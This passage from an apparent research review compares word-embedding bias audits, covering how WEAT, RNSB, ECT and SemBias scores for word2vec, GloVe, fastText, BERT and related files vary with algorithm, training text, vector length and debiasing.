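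Sesari and colleagues could not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the training text, because fastText and GloVe were trained on different texts. Other experiments do separate them. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), for example, found in *Are We Consistently Biased?* that WEAT results varied greatly between algorithms even on the same Wikipedia text. Sesari and colleagues also cite WEFE in support, saying that fastText ranked first on WEAT there, but it ranked third overall and first only on religion. Their results agree in part with a 2020 study by Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, which found the least racial and religious bias in fastText but the least gender bias in word2vec. Sesari and colleagues attribute the difference to the 2020 study's word lists.

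### Vector length

Sesari and colleagues compared vectors of different lengths within each of GloVe's Twitter and Wikipedia releases, so the algorithm and training text stayed the same. Increasing the Twitter vectors from 25 to 200 dimensions lowered scores on the first race test from 3.75 to 1.67 and on the careers test from 0.82 to 0.54, and Direct Bias fell from 0.48 to 0.04. SemBias also improved steadily, with the share of true gender pairs rising from 18% to 59%. The Wikipedia vectors showed a smaller gain on SemBias, from 70% at 50 dimensions to 79% at 300.

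The trend is less uniform elsewhere. Sesari and colleagues report that longer vectors are less biased in eight of the 14 combinations of WEAT test and corpus. They also cite ECT in support, but they treat a low score as a sign of less bias when it indicates more. ECT fell from 0.965 at 25 dimensions to 0.916 at 200 in the Twitter files, and from 0.763 at 50 to 0.743 at 300 in the Wikipedia files, so by this measure the longest vectors are slightly more biased than the shortest.

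Their explanation is that short vectors cannot express all the associations between words, so the associations they do hold show up as bias. The SemBias results fit this well, since a 25-dimensional file that picks the right gender pair in only 18% of cases is poor at analogies. Geometry may account for some of the rest, because random directions overlap more in fewer dimensions, by about 0.16 on average in 25 dimensions compared with 0.05 in 300. This raises Direct Bias regardless of what the vectors have learned about gender. Users comparing two files should at least use vectors of the same length, but WEFE's table compares 200-dimensional Twitter vectors with 300-dimensional vectors from everywhere else.

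### Three files on gender alone

Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023), in *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*, scored word2vec Google News, fastText wiki-news and GloVe 840B for gender bias only. They mainly wanted to know whether debiasing works equally well on all scores, but their results for the unaltered embeddings amount to a small audit. The table shows WEAT effect sizes and RNSB for seven comparisons, each testing a pair of word lists against words for men and women.

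| Comparison | WEAT: word2vec | WEAT: fastText | WEAT: GloVe 840B | RNSB: word2vec | RNSB: fastText | RNSB: GloVe 840B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.0059 | 0.0026 | 0.0075 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 |
| Science and arts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| Intelligence and appearance | 1.18 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.0069 | 0.0062 | 0.0100 |
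| Intelligence and sensitivity | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.0022 | 0.0021 | 0.0024 |
| Positive and negative words | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.42 | 0.0204 | 0.0499 | 0.0339 |
| Men's and women's roles | 1.83 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 0.0076 | 0.0029 | 0.0051 |

FastText has the effect size closest to zero in four of the seven comparisons, and the lowest or joint lowest RNSB in six. It has the highest RNSB of the three in the comparison with positive and negative words, which is the closest to Sweeney and Najafian's original test. Scores mostly vary less between files than between comparisons. All three files score about 1.8 on men's and women's roles and about 0.4 on careers and families. Caliskan and colleagues found much larger effects for careers and families in the same GloVe and word2vec files, but they used first names where Fersini and colleagues used words such as pronouns.

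Whether GloVe or word2vec looks more biased again depends on the metric. GloVe has the highest RNSB in five of the seven comparisons. Fersini and colleagues treat higher ECT scores as better, and by that reading word2vec is the worst of the three on ten of the 12 word lists, while GloVe and fastText are about equal. All three do badly on appearance words, with scores of 0.36 for word2vec, 0.45 for GloVe and 0.51 for fastText.

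The SemBias results are the best supported because two teams computed them separately. Fersini and colleagues found that the true gender pair ranked first in 91% of questions for fastText, 84% for GloVe and 83% for word2vec. Sesari and colleagues got 92%, 83% and 83% for the same files. Stereotyped pairs also ranked first at similar rates in the two studies, 6.5% and 5.5% for fastText and 13.4% in both for word2vec.

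Fersini and colleagues then applied hard debiasing and soft debiasing, a milder method that reduces the gender component of neutral words while preserving the relations between vectors as far as possible. Both methods brought most WEAT effect sizes near zero, but the effect size for men's and women's roles stayed between 0.74 and 1.06. On SemBias, the share of stereotypes fell in every file, but so did the share of true gender pairs. For fastText, true pairs fell from 91% to 82% after hard debiasing and to 78% after soft debiasing, while unrelated pairs rose from 2% to 12% and 18%. The debiased files score better on WEAT, RNSB and ECT but are less accurate at matching pairs such as "gentleman" and "lady" to "he" and "she".

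## Audits that compare patterns of association

Rankings such as WEFE's average results over many word lists, so an embedding's rank does not show which groups it associates with which words. Other studies have looked at those associations directly and at whether different embeddings share them.

### Seven files and 3,623 sentiment words

Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, first searched the literature in April 2019 and found 28 papers on bias in word embeddings. Of these, 26 mentioned gender and 15 mentioned race or ethnicity, but few mentioned age or religion and none mentioned political or sexual orientation. Nineteen of the gender papers described bias against women, and none considered bias against men.

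Rozado therefore tested all these traits, along with class and looks, in seven files: word2vec Google News, GloVe 6B, GloVe Twitter with 200 dimensions, both Common Crawl GloVe files, and the fastText wiki-news and crawl files with subwords.

For each trait Rozado built a "cultural axis". The gender axis, for example, starts from the sum of the vectors for words such as "man" and "men", rescaled to length 1 to give a male pole M. Words such as "woman" and "women" give a female pole F in the same way. The axis g runs from one pole to the other, and a word's position on it is the dot product of its vector with g:

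$$g=\frac{F-M}{\lVert F-M\rVert},\qquad \operatorname{position}(w)=w\cdot g$$

Rozado then took 3,623 words from the Harvard General Inquirer, a lexicon that labels words as positive or negative, and computed the Spearman correlation between the words' labels and their positions on each axis. A correlation of 0 means positive words lean towards neither pole. As a check, Rozado built axes from death to life and from dictatorship to democracy in the Google News file, and positive words leaned towards life and democracy, as expected.

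| Axis | Pole nearer to the positive words | How consistent across the seven files |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women, ordinary words | Women | Most gender axes in most files; GloVe Twitter has no overall lean |
| Men and women, first names | Neither | Close to neutral in five files |
| Ethnic groups, general terms | Mixed | Files differ in direction and size |
| White and African American first names | White names | Most files |
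| Young and old | The young | Consistent |
| Good-looking and plain | The good-looking | Consistent |
| Rich and working or middle class | The rich | Consistent |
| Sexual orientation | Unclear | Some files neutral, others opposed |
| Religious and non-religious | The religious | Several files |
| Christians and Muslims | Christians | Consistent, mild to moderate |
| Liberals and conservatives | Liberals | All seven files |

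Each result is relative to the opposite pole. For instance, a negative lean for conservatives means only that negative words lie closer to conservatives than to liberals.

The files' results correlated with one another at 0.77 on average. Rozado takes this as a sign that the files independently captured associations common to many kinds of text. But the files are not fully independent, because three of the seven were trained on Common Crawl text and two others on text that includes Wikipedia.

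### How far the results depend on the words

Rozado repeated the test with 16 other sentiment lexicons, and the results from different lexicons correlated at 0.84 on average. The exception was the set of 50 pleasant and unpleasant words from WEAT, which showed no lean on the main gender axis, while the other lexicons often placed positive words nearer to women. On religion, the WEAT set hinted at a negative association with faith, while most of the others had a mild negative association with lack of faith. Rozado attributes these differences to the set's small size. A large lexicon can also miss an association. The Harvard words showed no overall lean against common nouns for African Americans, but many of the other lexicons showed a slight and consistent one.

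To test whether the results also depended on the words that define the poles, Rozado deleted a random 25%, 50% or 75% of them, rebuilt each axis and reran the test 500 times for each size of cut. With 25% deleted, the results were almost identical to the originals. Larger cuts often weakened the associations but rarely reversed them, and axes built from long lists, such as first names, barely changed even at 75%.

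So no single word is responsible for an axis. But every shortened list is drawn from the list Rozado chose, so the test cannot show what a different list would give. Rozado's gender results suggest that the kind of word matters, because positive words lean towards women when the poles are ordinary words such as "man" and "woman" but hardly at all when the poles are first names.

### Whether every association deserves the name "bias"

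Rozado concludes that concern about embeddings harming women is "perhaps overstated". "Engineer" and "programmer" lie closer to words for men, but so do "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer", and across thousands of words the positive ones tend to lie closer to words for women.

Rozado also doubts that "bias" is the right word for everything in the table. The definition common in this literature counts any difference between groups as bias. But old age is associated with death, which people dread, and most people would like to be rich and good-looking, so negative words near "old" or "poor" may reflect ordinary human preferences. Rozado has the same doubt about associations that reflect the labour market, such as "nurse" with "woman", and wants one term for models that reproduce accurate but uneven statistics and another for models that treat a group badly because they fail to represent it properly.

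*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the study that introduced RND, compared the gender lean of occupations in the Google News vectors with the proportion of women in each job and with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected. The ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the vectors' gender lean, and the proportion of women accounted for 41%. When both were included in one regression, only the ratings remained significant. The raters were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who may not represent the country, but the result counts against the idea that the vectors reflect only who does which job.

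Another weakness of the sentiment argument is that a word can be pleasant and still belong to a demeaning stereotype. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, used nearly 20,000 words that people had rated for pleasantness, arousal (how active a word feels) and dominance (how much control it conveys). Words that leaned more female were slightly more pleasant (a correlation of 0.09), but they were also lower in arousal and dominance, and the correlation with dominance was stronger (−0.19). This supports Rozado's finding that positive words lean female, but a lexicon that sorts words only into positive and negative will miss the tendency for words about power to lean male.

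In one analysis, Rozado looked beyond positive and negative labels, because lexicons label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, although one invites sympathy and the other blame. Rozado made an axis from each of 3,872 pairs of opposites in WordNet, a lexical database, and looked for those that aligned most closely with each cultural axis. Conservatives aligned with words for bad character, such as "narrowminded", "intolerant" and "uncompassionate", and liberals with "broad-minded", "generous" and "tolerant". This may be partly because "liberal" also means generous or open-minded in ordinary English.

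The cause of an association also matters less to the people it affects than to the researchers who study it. In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a research note for the Financial Conduct Authority, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) give the example of Amazon's recruitment software, which the company scrapped in 2018. The software learned from past CVs, mostly from men, and linked male-related words to technology jobs. The researchers argue that this bias was harmful even if it accurately reflected the data. Rozado's distinction helps explain where an association comes from, but it does not settle whether a firm should use a file that contains it.

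### The gender lean of a whole vocabulary

Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues measured gender associations in GloVe 840B and the fastText crawl file, scoring every word rather than only preselected lists. Each score is WEAT's single-word association, computed with eight female and eight male words, divided by the standard deviation of all 16 cosines. The table shows the share of words that lean male.

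| Most frequent words | GloVe 840B | fastText crawl |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

They describe fastText as slightly less biased. That is true of the most common words, but the order reverses at 100,000.

The two files also differ in which parts of speech are associated with each gender. Caliskan and colleagues report in their 2022 abstract that the top male words are typically verbs and the top female words adjectives and adverbs. Among the 10,000 most frequent male words and the 10,000 most frequent female words, fastText has more male verbs than female ones (613 against 482), but GloVe has more female verbs (769 against 594). Both files have more female adjectives than male ones, by a wide margin in GloVe (857 against 495) and a narrow one in fastText (570 against 524). GloVe has more female adverbs, while fastText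 has slightly more male ones.

For GloVe, the researchers also grouped the 1,000 most frequent words with at least a medium lean towards each gender into 11 clusters. The male clusters include engineering, sports, religion, war and technology companies. The female clusters include fashion, cooking and beauty, as well as two made up of sexual profanity and pornographic terms. "Girl" and "Mom" fall into these two, presumably because of the web pages on which they appear.

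The 77% figure is probably inflated by the way the score works. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, used the same 16 gender words and found that frequent words lean male in both GloVe 6B and word2vec Google News. The male lean affects roughly the 3,000 most common words in GloVe, but the large shift in word2vec is confined to the top 100.

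To find out why frequent words lean male, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia five times and trained new GloVe and word2vec vectors on the results. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its context, which removes any stereotypes. Frequent words still leaned strongly male. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the vectors encode how common a word is, and that male words are more common. Wikipedia has 11.8 million uses of "he" and 3.5 million of "she". *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) adds that, with GloVe, changing how often "he" occurs can reverse the gender ranking of words.

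Valentini and colleagues did not test GloVe 840B, so it is unknown how much of the 77% is an artefact of word frequency. The comparison between GloVe and fastText is also uncertain, because frequency may distort one more than the other.

Word frequency is unlikely to explain why Rozado's positive words lean female. Caliskan and colleagues found in 2022 that pleasant words tend to be more frequent, with a correlation of 0.23, so distortion from frequency should push positive words towards men. But it could exaggerate Rozado's result for African American names. Valentini and colleagues expect the same effect wherever the words for two groups differ in frequency. If those names are rarer in the training texts than the white names, they may end up closer to negative words just because both are uncommon. Rozado does not adjust for frequency.

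### The Financial Conduct Authority's six embeddings

Dwyer and colleagues tested three embedding files and three language models. The files were GloVe 6B, word2vec Google News and a set of word2vec vectors that comes with spaCy, a language-processing program. The language models, BERT, GPT-2 and SBERT, compute a vector for whatever text they receive instead of storing one for each word, so the researchers gave them single words and saved the resulting vectors. They kept only the 58,264 words that all six had in common.

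Their simplest test used 95 analogies that combined six pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "able" and "disabled", with 16 words such as "educated", "senior" and "mortgage". For "man is to educated as woman is to …", the program starts with the vector for "educated", subtracts "man", adds "woman", and returns the word nearest to the result. The researchers judged whether each answer reflected a stereotype and whether it made sense. GloVe, for example, completed "able is to finance as disabled is to" with "welfare", which they counted as biased, and "man is to educated as woman is to" with "elected", which they counted as wrong.

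They then applied hard debiasing for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and social class, one after another, and repeated the test.

| Embedding | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe 6B | 17 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| word2vec Google News | 19 | 30 | 22 | 51 |
| spaCy | 24 | 37 | 26 | 53 |
| BERT | 16 | 41 | 53 | 87 |
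| GPT-2 | 5 | 27 | 88 | 90 |
| SBERT | 4 | 29 | 4 | 35 |

GPT-2 and SBERT gave nearly the same low number of biased answers before debiasing, but for different reasons. GPT-2 got 88 of the 95 analogies wrong, so it had little chance to produce a recognisable stereotype. It is designed to process words in context, and its vectors for isolated words seem to carry little meaning. When Dwyer and colleagues listed the six words at each end of each bias direction, 35 of the 36 words at one end began with "exc", such as "excavator" and "excuses", whether the trait was gender, age or disability. SBERT gave only four wrong answers, so its low count is better evidence of fewer stereotypes, at least on this test.

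#### Direct Bias gives a different order

Dwyer and colleagues also measured how far every word in the shared vocabulary leans along each bias direction. They reported the mean and standard deviation of the signed values, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged the absolute values for occupation words. They judged GloVe more biased than word2vec, although GloVe had produced two fewer biased analogies. BERT had the largest average lean on gender, age and disability, although it had produced fewer biased analogies than any of the three files. The spaCy vectors had produced the largest number of biased analogies but had the smallest average lean on gender.

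These averages are hard to interpret. Male and female leanings cancel out in a signed mean, and a component shared by all of a model's vectors can produce a large mean on its own. The spread is not much easier to interpret. For word2vec it ranges from 5.8 to 7.6, depending on the trait, but if these are cosines multiplied by 100, as seems likely, a random direction in 300 dimensions would give 5.8 without any bias. Dwyer and colleagues warn that no bias direction explained more than 40% of the variation between the word pairs that defined it, except in GPT-2. GPT-2's higher figure is not reassuring, given the words its directions picked out.

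#### The missing link between gender, work and family

Using WEAT, Dwyer and colleagues found no significant association between gender and work or family in any of the six embeddings. The 2017 WEAT study had found a strong one in the same word2vec file. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the 2017 study used first names, while they used words such as "he" and "she".

The figures in their appendix point to another explanation. The effect size is −0.55 for GloVe (p = 0.995) and −0.57 for word2vec (p = 0.996). Their word pairs put the female word first, and the work words come before the family words. If the program kept that order, a negative score means that the female words are further from work than the male words are, which is the stereotype, and a one-sided test in the other direction would miss it. A p-value of 0.995 would then mean that at most 0.5% of random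 regroupings of the words show the stereotype more strongly than the real grouping. On this reading, GloVe and word2vec both contain the association at a moderate and nearly equal strength, and the language models have it weakly or not at all. Fersini and colleagues, who also avoided first names, found effects of a similar size.

The researchers may have missed other stereotypes because of the same problem. They count the association between disability and poor health as absent, even though its effect sizes, −1.75 in GloVe and −1.77 in word2vec, are among the largest in the study.

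#### What hard debiasing did

Hard debiasing shrank most WEAT effects, bringing the gender and work effect to −0.04 in GloVe and −0.01 in word2vec. It also reduced the average Direct Bias almost to zero in the three files and SBERT, as it is designed to do. But biased analogies and wrong answers both became more common in all six embeddings. Biased answers fell only for the gender analogies, from 15 to 14, and rose from 28 to 78 for the disability analogies.

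Many of the new answers were repeats. GPT-2 gave "uncle" for every analogy with "man" and "woman", and the spaCy vectors gave "unemployed" for ten of the 15 with "rich" and "poor". The arithmetic of the method probably explains this. After debiasing, "woman" minus "man" points purely along the gender direction, and neutral words have no component in that direction. Adding this difference to any neutral word, such as "educated", therefore favours the few words that still have a gender component.

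The method also did not remove the underlying information. Dwyer and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a debiased vector which way the word had leaned before debiasing. It was right 92% of the time for gender in GloVe and more than 77% of the time for every other trait and embedding, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What a shared direction means for choosing a file

Garg and colleagues also checked their result for women's jobs in two GloVe files, one trained on Common Crawl and one on Wikipedia and newswire, and concluded that gender and ethnic bias is "generally consistent across embeddings". Occupations with more women do lean more female in all three files, but the correlation between the lean and the proportion of women is 0.68 in the Google News file, 0.36 in the Common Crawl file and 0.29 in the Wikipedia file. The 2017 WEAT study used a different list of jobs and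 a different score and found a correlation of 0.90 in a Common Crawl GloVe file, so the measured strength of even this well-known association varies greatly with the method.

Strength also varies between algorithms trained on the same text. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2026) trained separate embeddings on 2018 tweets from each American state and Washington, D.C. In states where words such as "dangerous" and "scary" leaned more female, women earned less relative to men. This held with all four algorithms tested, but the lean explained 61% of the variation in the pay gap with skip-gram word2vec and only 30% with GloVe. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers used data from all the states to pick the words that fitted best.

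Because the common embeddings agree on direction, switching between them is unlikely to remove an association. A developer who wants software to treat liberals and conservatives alike, or the young and the old, will find bias in the same direction in all seven of Rozado's embeddings. The choice of embedding can still change how strong the bias is, which a correlation such as 0.77 does not measure.

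GloVe Twitter is the only file in Rozado's study without an overall gender lean, but it also did worst on the study's nine tests of word similarity and analogy, averaging 0.36 where the others scored between 0.47 and 0.58. Its vectors may be less gender-biased because of how people write on Twitter, or they may just be less precise, as GPT-2's are for single words. Bias scores alone cannot separate these explanations, so a user also needs to measure accuracy on the same vocabulary before treating such an embedding as a better choice.

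## Comparisons that hold the algorithm or the text fixed

GloVe Twitter's lack of an overall gender lean could come from the way people write tweets, from the GloVe algorithm or from imprecise vectors. Scoring more released files does not help choose between these explanations, because each file combines one algorithm with one training text, and few of the possible combinations exist. The table sorts the seven files that Rozado tested by algorithm and text, with sizes in tokens.

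| Algorithm | Google News | Wikipedia with news | Tweets | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 100 billion | none | none | none |
| GloVe | none | 6 billion | 27 billion | 42 billion and 840 billion |
| fastText | none | 16 billion | none | 600 billion |

Word2vec is paired only with Google News, and no other algorithm is paired with that text, so a low score for word2vec might come from the news text as easily as from the algorithm. GloVe and fastText share two columns, but their texts differ in size and date, and fastText's Wikipedia file also includes a general web corpus. Sesari and colleagues therefore could not tell what made fastText score lower than GloVe. To find out, researchers have to run several algorithms on one text, or one algorithm on several texts.

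Ideally, these comparisons would match the training settings too. Two word2vec files can differ in vector length, in how often a word must occur to get a vector, and in how many neighbouring words count as context (the window). Only some of the studies below match these settings.

### Four algorithms on Wikipedia

In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš ran the ten WEAT tests from 2017 on vectors trained on English Wikipedia. They compared GloVe, fastText, word2vec's continuous bag-of-words version (CBOW) and Dict2vec, which also learns from dictionary definitions. They then compared GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, Common Crawl and tweets. The table gives the effect sizes from both experiments, with an asterisk marking those that are not significant at the 5% level.

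| Test | CBOW, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia | Dict2vec, Wikipedia | GloVe, Wikipedia | GloVe, Common Crawl | GloVe, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.45 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| White and Black names (test 3) | −0.28* | −0.09* | – | 1.16 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| White and Black names (test 4) | −0.35* | −0.17* | – | 1.36 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
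| White and Black names (test 5) | −0.36* | −0.18* | – | 1.40 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Male and female names, career or family | 1.78 | 1.83 | – | 1.75 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.16 | 1.1 | −0.2* |
| Science and arts | 0.39* | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.28* | 1.3 | 0.6* |
| Physical and mental illness | 1.55 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.35 | 1.4 | 0.7* |
| Young and old people's names | 0.09* | −0.61* | – | 1.17 | 1.3 | 0.8* |

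The asterisk on GloVe's 1.28 for science is probably a misprint. Lauscher and Glavaš describe GloVe as biased on every test, and they report the same figure, rounded, without an asterisk in their comparison of texts.

The algorithms' results differ most on race. GloVe strongly associates Black names with unpleasant words, with effect sizes from 1.16 to 1.40. CBOW and fastText give small negative effect sizes that are not significant, although all three were trained on the same encyclopedia. The gap between the highest and lowest effect sizes reaches 1.76 on one race test and 1.78 on age.

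On careers and families, however, the three algorithms with scores are within 0.08 of one another, and all the algorithms produce a significant association for flowers, instruments, mathematics and illness. Apart from science, the tests where their results disagree all use first names. The careers test also uses names, but very common ones such as John and Amy. This suggests that the algorithms differ in how they handle rarer names, not that CBOW and fastText are less biased in general.

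Lauscher and Glavaš offer a different explanation for fastText, which builds word vectors partly from strings of letters (subwords). They suggest that it may therefore depend less on which words occur together and so pick up less bias from them. They did not test this, and two results in their own table cast doubt on it. CBOW does not use subwords, yet it scores lower than fastText on race. FastText also scores higher than GloVe on six of the ten tests, including the one on careers. Sesari and colleagues' scores for the two wiki-news files also suggest that subwords have a modest effect, since the subword version did better on two of the three race tests but not on the third.

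Dict2vec has the highest score on two of the five tests it was scored on, and ties for the highest on another. It has no scores for the other five because its vocabulary lacks most of the first names. Lauscher and Glavaš had expected dictionaries to be more objective than an encyclopedia. They believe that Dict2vec spreads associations already in the text to words linked by definition, but they did not test this either. When they replaced cosine similarity with straight-line distance, fastText's effect sizes changed by no more than 0.1.

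Friedman and colleagues trained skip-gram, CBOW, GloVe and fastText on tweets from American states, using a window of 10 words and 200 dimensions for each and dropping words that occurred fewer than five times. They measured how well gender associations tracked real inequality between states, so their results don't show which algorithm is the most biased. In states where words about crime leaned more female, fewer legislators were women. This lean explained 49% of the variation with skip-gram, 33% with CBOW, 19% with GloVe and 17% with fastText. But with all four algorithms, the lean of words about science and technology degrees explained between 26% and 30% of the variation in women's share of mathematics and computing degrees. Changing the bias score had a smaller effect than changing the algorithm. For the crime words, skip-gram's 49% fell to 39% when they measured distances from the average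 male and female vectors instead of positions on a gender axis.

### GloVe on three texts

Embeddings trained on Common Crawl score higher than those trained on Wikipedia on seven of the ten tests in Lauscher and Glavaš's rounded figures, the same on two and lower on one. The average difference is 0.09, and the largest is 0.3, on one of the race tests. The largest gap between algorithms is about 1.8, so the choice of algorithm mattered far more than the choice between these two texts, at least on the tests where the algorithms disagree. Neither choice made much difference on careers.

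This result may not hold for other algorithms, because Lauscher and Glavaš changed the text only for GloVe. Word2vec seems more sensitive to its training text. In the 2017 WEAT study, the word2vec vectors trained on Google News showed the expected association on all three race tests, whereas CBOW trained on Wikipedia shows it on none. The Google News corpus is much larger than Wikipedia, and the settings may differ, so news writing itself may not be the cause of the difference.

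Vectors trained on tweets score lowest on all ten tests, on average 0.5 below those trained on Wikipedia. The association between mathematics and men disappears, falling from 1.2 to −0.2. Lauscher and Glavaš call this surprising and do not explain it. People on Twitter may express fewer stereotypes, but the harmless association between musical instruments and pleasant words also weakens, from 1.5 to 1.0. That score should have stayed about the same if the vectors were accurate and only the prejudice had gone, whereas less accurate vectors would lower both the stereotyped and the harmless associations.

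The amount of text can also affect the score, and Lauscher and Glavaš do not report matching their three texts for size. In *AraWEAT*, Lauscher, Takieddin and colleagues (2020) examined the effect of size by training CBOW on smaller and larger samples of Arabic news from different years. With 300,000 sentences per year, they found no significant association between mathematics and men in any year, but with a million they found one in 2009, 2015 and 2017, with effect sizes between 0.92 and 0.97. The larger samples also gave better vectors, measured by how well they predicted people's judgements of sentence similarity. A low bias score may therefore simply mean that the algorithm had too little text to learn from.

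They also scored released Arabic files which, unlike the English files, include skip-gram and CBOW each trained on both Wikipedia and Twitter. On science and the arts, moving from Wikipedia to Twitter changed the effect size from 0.13 to −0.98 with skip-gram, but only from −0.38 to −0.49 with CBOW. None of the four embeddings showed a significant stereotype. The effect of the training text therefore depends on the algorithm, and a comparison made with one algorithm may not hold for another. Across all their tests, they found that text from Twitter was on average no more biased than text from Wikipedia, as in English.

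### News, tweets and medical papers

*Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains* (2019) compared vectors trained on more specialised texts, including the word2vec Google News file, vectors from 400 million tweets, and two sets from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Chaloner and Maldonado also trained their own vectors on GAP, a small sample of Wikipedia that other researchers had built to contain equal numbers of male and female pronouns. The table shows WEAT effect sizes for five pairs of word lists, each compared with words such as "he" and "she". Asterisks again mark effects that are not significant.

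| Word lists | Google News | Twitter | PubMed, window of 2 | PubMed, window of 30 | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.37 | 1.31 | −0.42* | 0.67* | 1.44 |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.02 | 0.65* | −1.40* | −1.20* | 1.04* |
| Science and arts | 1.25 | 0.74* | −0.98* | −0.37* | 0.71* |
| Intelligence and appearance | 0.98 | 0.37* | 0.18* | 0.36* | −0.64* |
| Strength and weakness | 0.89 | 0.20* | 0.48* | 0.72 | 0.77 |

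Google News shows significant gender bias in all five comparisons, Twitter in one, and PubMed in one or none depending on the window. Chaloner and Maldonado had expected a lot of bias in tweets. They suggest that hashtags and unusual spellings such as "alwaaaaays" spread a word's uses across many variants, which weakens the associations of the standard spelling. They didn't test this, but it would also explain the low scores for tweets in the GloVe comparison.

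They conclude that PubMed has the least gender bias, but this holds only for bias in the stereotypical direction. PubMed's effect of −1.40 for mathematics and the arts is further from zero than any effect in Google News. Its p-value is 0.9996 because the test detects only a link between mathematics and men, and in PubMed the mathematical words lie closer to the female words than the arts words do. This is probably weak evidence about medical researchers' views on mathematics, since "novel", on the arts list, usually means "new" in a medical paper, and "addition", on the mathematics list, is often part of "in addition".

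The two PubMed sets are the best-controlled comparison in the study because they share the same text and algorithm and differ only in window size. In the sentence "the nurse gave the patient her medicine", a window of two gives "nurse" the neighbours "the", "gave" and "the", and a window of 30 adds "patient", "her" and "medicine". Wider windows tend to capture shared topics, and narrower ones grammatical similarity. The wider window moved every effect towards the stereotype, by between 0.18 (intelligence and appearance) and 1.09 (careers and families). The latter is more than three times the largest difference between Wikipedia and Common Crawl in GloVe, so the label "word2vec on PubMed" is not enough to predict a file's score.

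The GAP results are harder to interpret because the vocabulary has only 7,400 words. It lacks six of the eight mathematics words, 21 of the 25 words for intelligence and 18 of the 25 for appearance. Chaloner and Maldonado's vectors from Google News and Twitter include every test word, and those from PubMed lack only one. GAP has as many female pronouns as male ones, but this does not balance what its sentences say about men and women, and its vectors still link men with careers and strength.

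Chaloner and Maldonado only partly matched the algorithms. They describe the Google News, Twitter and PubMed vectors as skip-gram, but they used fastText for GAP, and a different team trained each of those three released sets. The contrast between Google News and Twitter could therefore come partly from the teams' training choices.

Fixed word lists may also miss stereotypes that belong to one kind of text. To find stereotypes outside those lists, Chaloner and Maldonado grouped the Google News vectors into 3,000 clusters and listed the most male and most female words in each. One cluster about food has "juicy_steaks" on the male side and "decorate_cupcakes" on the female side. Its effect size is 1.97, close to the maximum of 2, but it is that high largely because they chose the words for their gender lean.

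### Which algorithm recovers the bias in a text

Different algorithms give different bias scores for the same text, but comparing them doesn't show which score is right, because nobody knows how biased a text such as Wikipedia is. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, tried to solve this problem by using texts whose relative bias they thought they could predict. They collected 520,798 articles published between 2010 and 2021 by 47 American news outlets, which a media-ratings site had labelled liberal, neutral or conservative. Psychologists have found that conservatives report more prejudice towards groups that challenge traditional values, so the researchers expected conservative outlets to score higher than liberal ones for bias against women, African Americans and Muslims.

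Four methods produced vectors from each group of articles, with word2vec as the baseline. Frequency-agnostic embedding trains a language model while penalising it if a classifier can tell rare words from common ones by their vectors. The other two methods use BERT, a language model already trained on other text. One trains BERT further on the articles and then gives it single words. The other averages the vectors that BERT computes for each word across all its appearances in the articles.

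The table shows the conservative effect size minus the liberal one, which should be positive if the expectation is right. The last column shows how well the vectors' similarities correlate with human ratings on a standard set of word pairs, across the three groups of articles.

| Method | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.38 | 0.04 | −0.60 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
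| Frequency-agnostic | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.55 to 0.57 |
| BERT, trained further | 0.40 | −0.18 | −0.43 | 0.25 to 0.48 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.62 to 0.65 |

No method did best on all three types of bias. Further-trained BERT had the largest difference in the expected direction on gender, but its differences on ethnicity and religion went in the opposite direction. The averaged BERT vectors always gave differences in the expected direction, but these were close to zero on a scale with a maximum of 4.

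Word2vec ranks a close second on gender, but its vectors are almost useless here because their similarities are unrelated to human judgements. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that word2vec had too few articles to learn from. That cannot be the whole reason, because the frequency-agnostic method was also trained from scratch and did far better on the same articles.

The choice of method changes the scores more than the politics of the outlets does. Even with word2vec excluded, effect sizes for the same articles differ between methods by 0.18 to 0.75, and the difference for religion is about 0.7 in each group of articles. Within any one of the three remaining methods, liberal and conservative outlets differ by at most 0.43. Spliethöver and colleagues conclude that a WEAT value is useful only relative to a reference.

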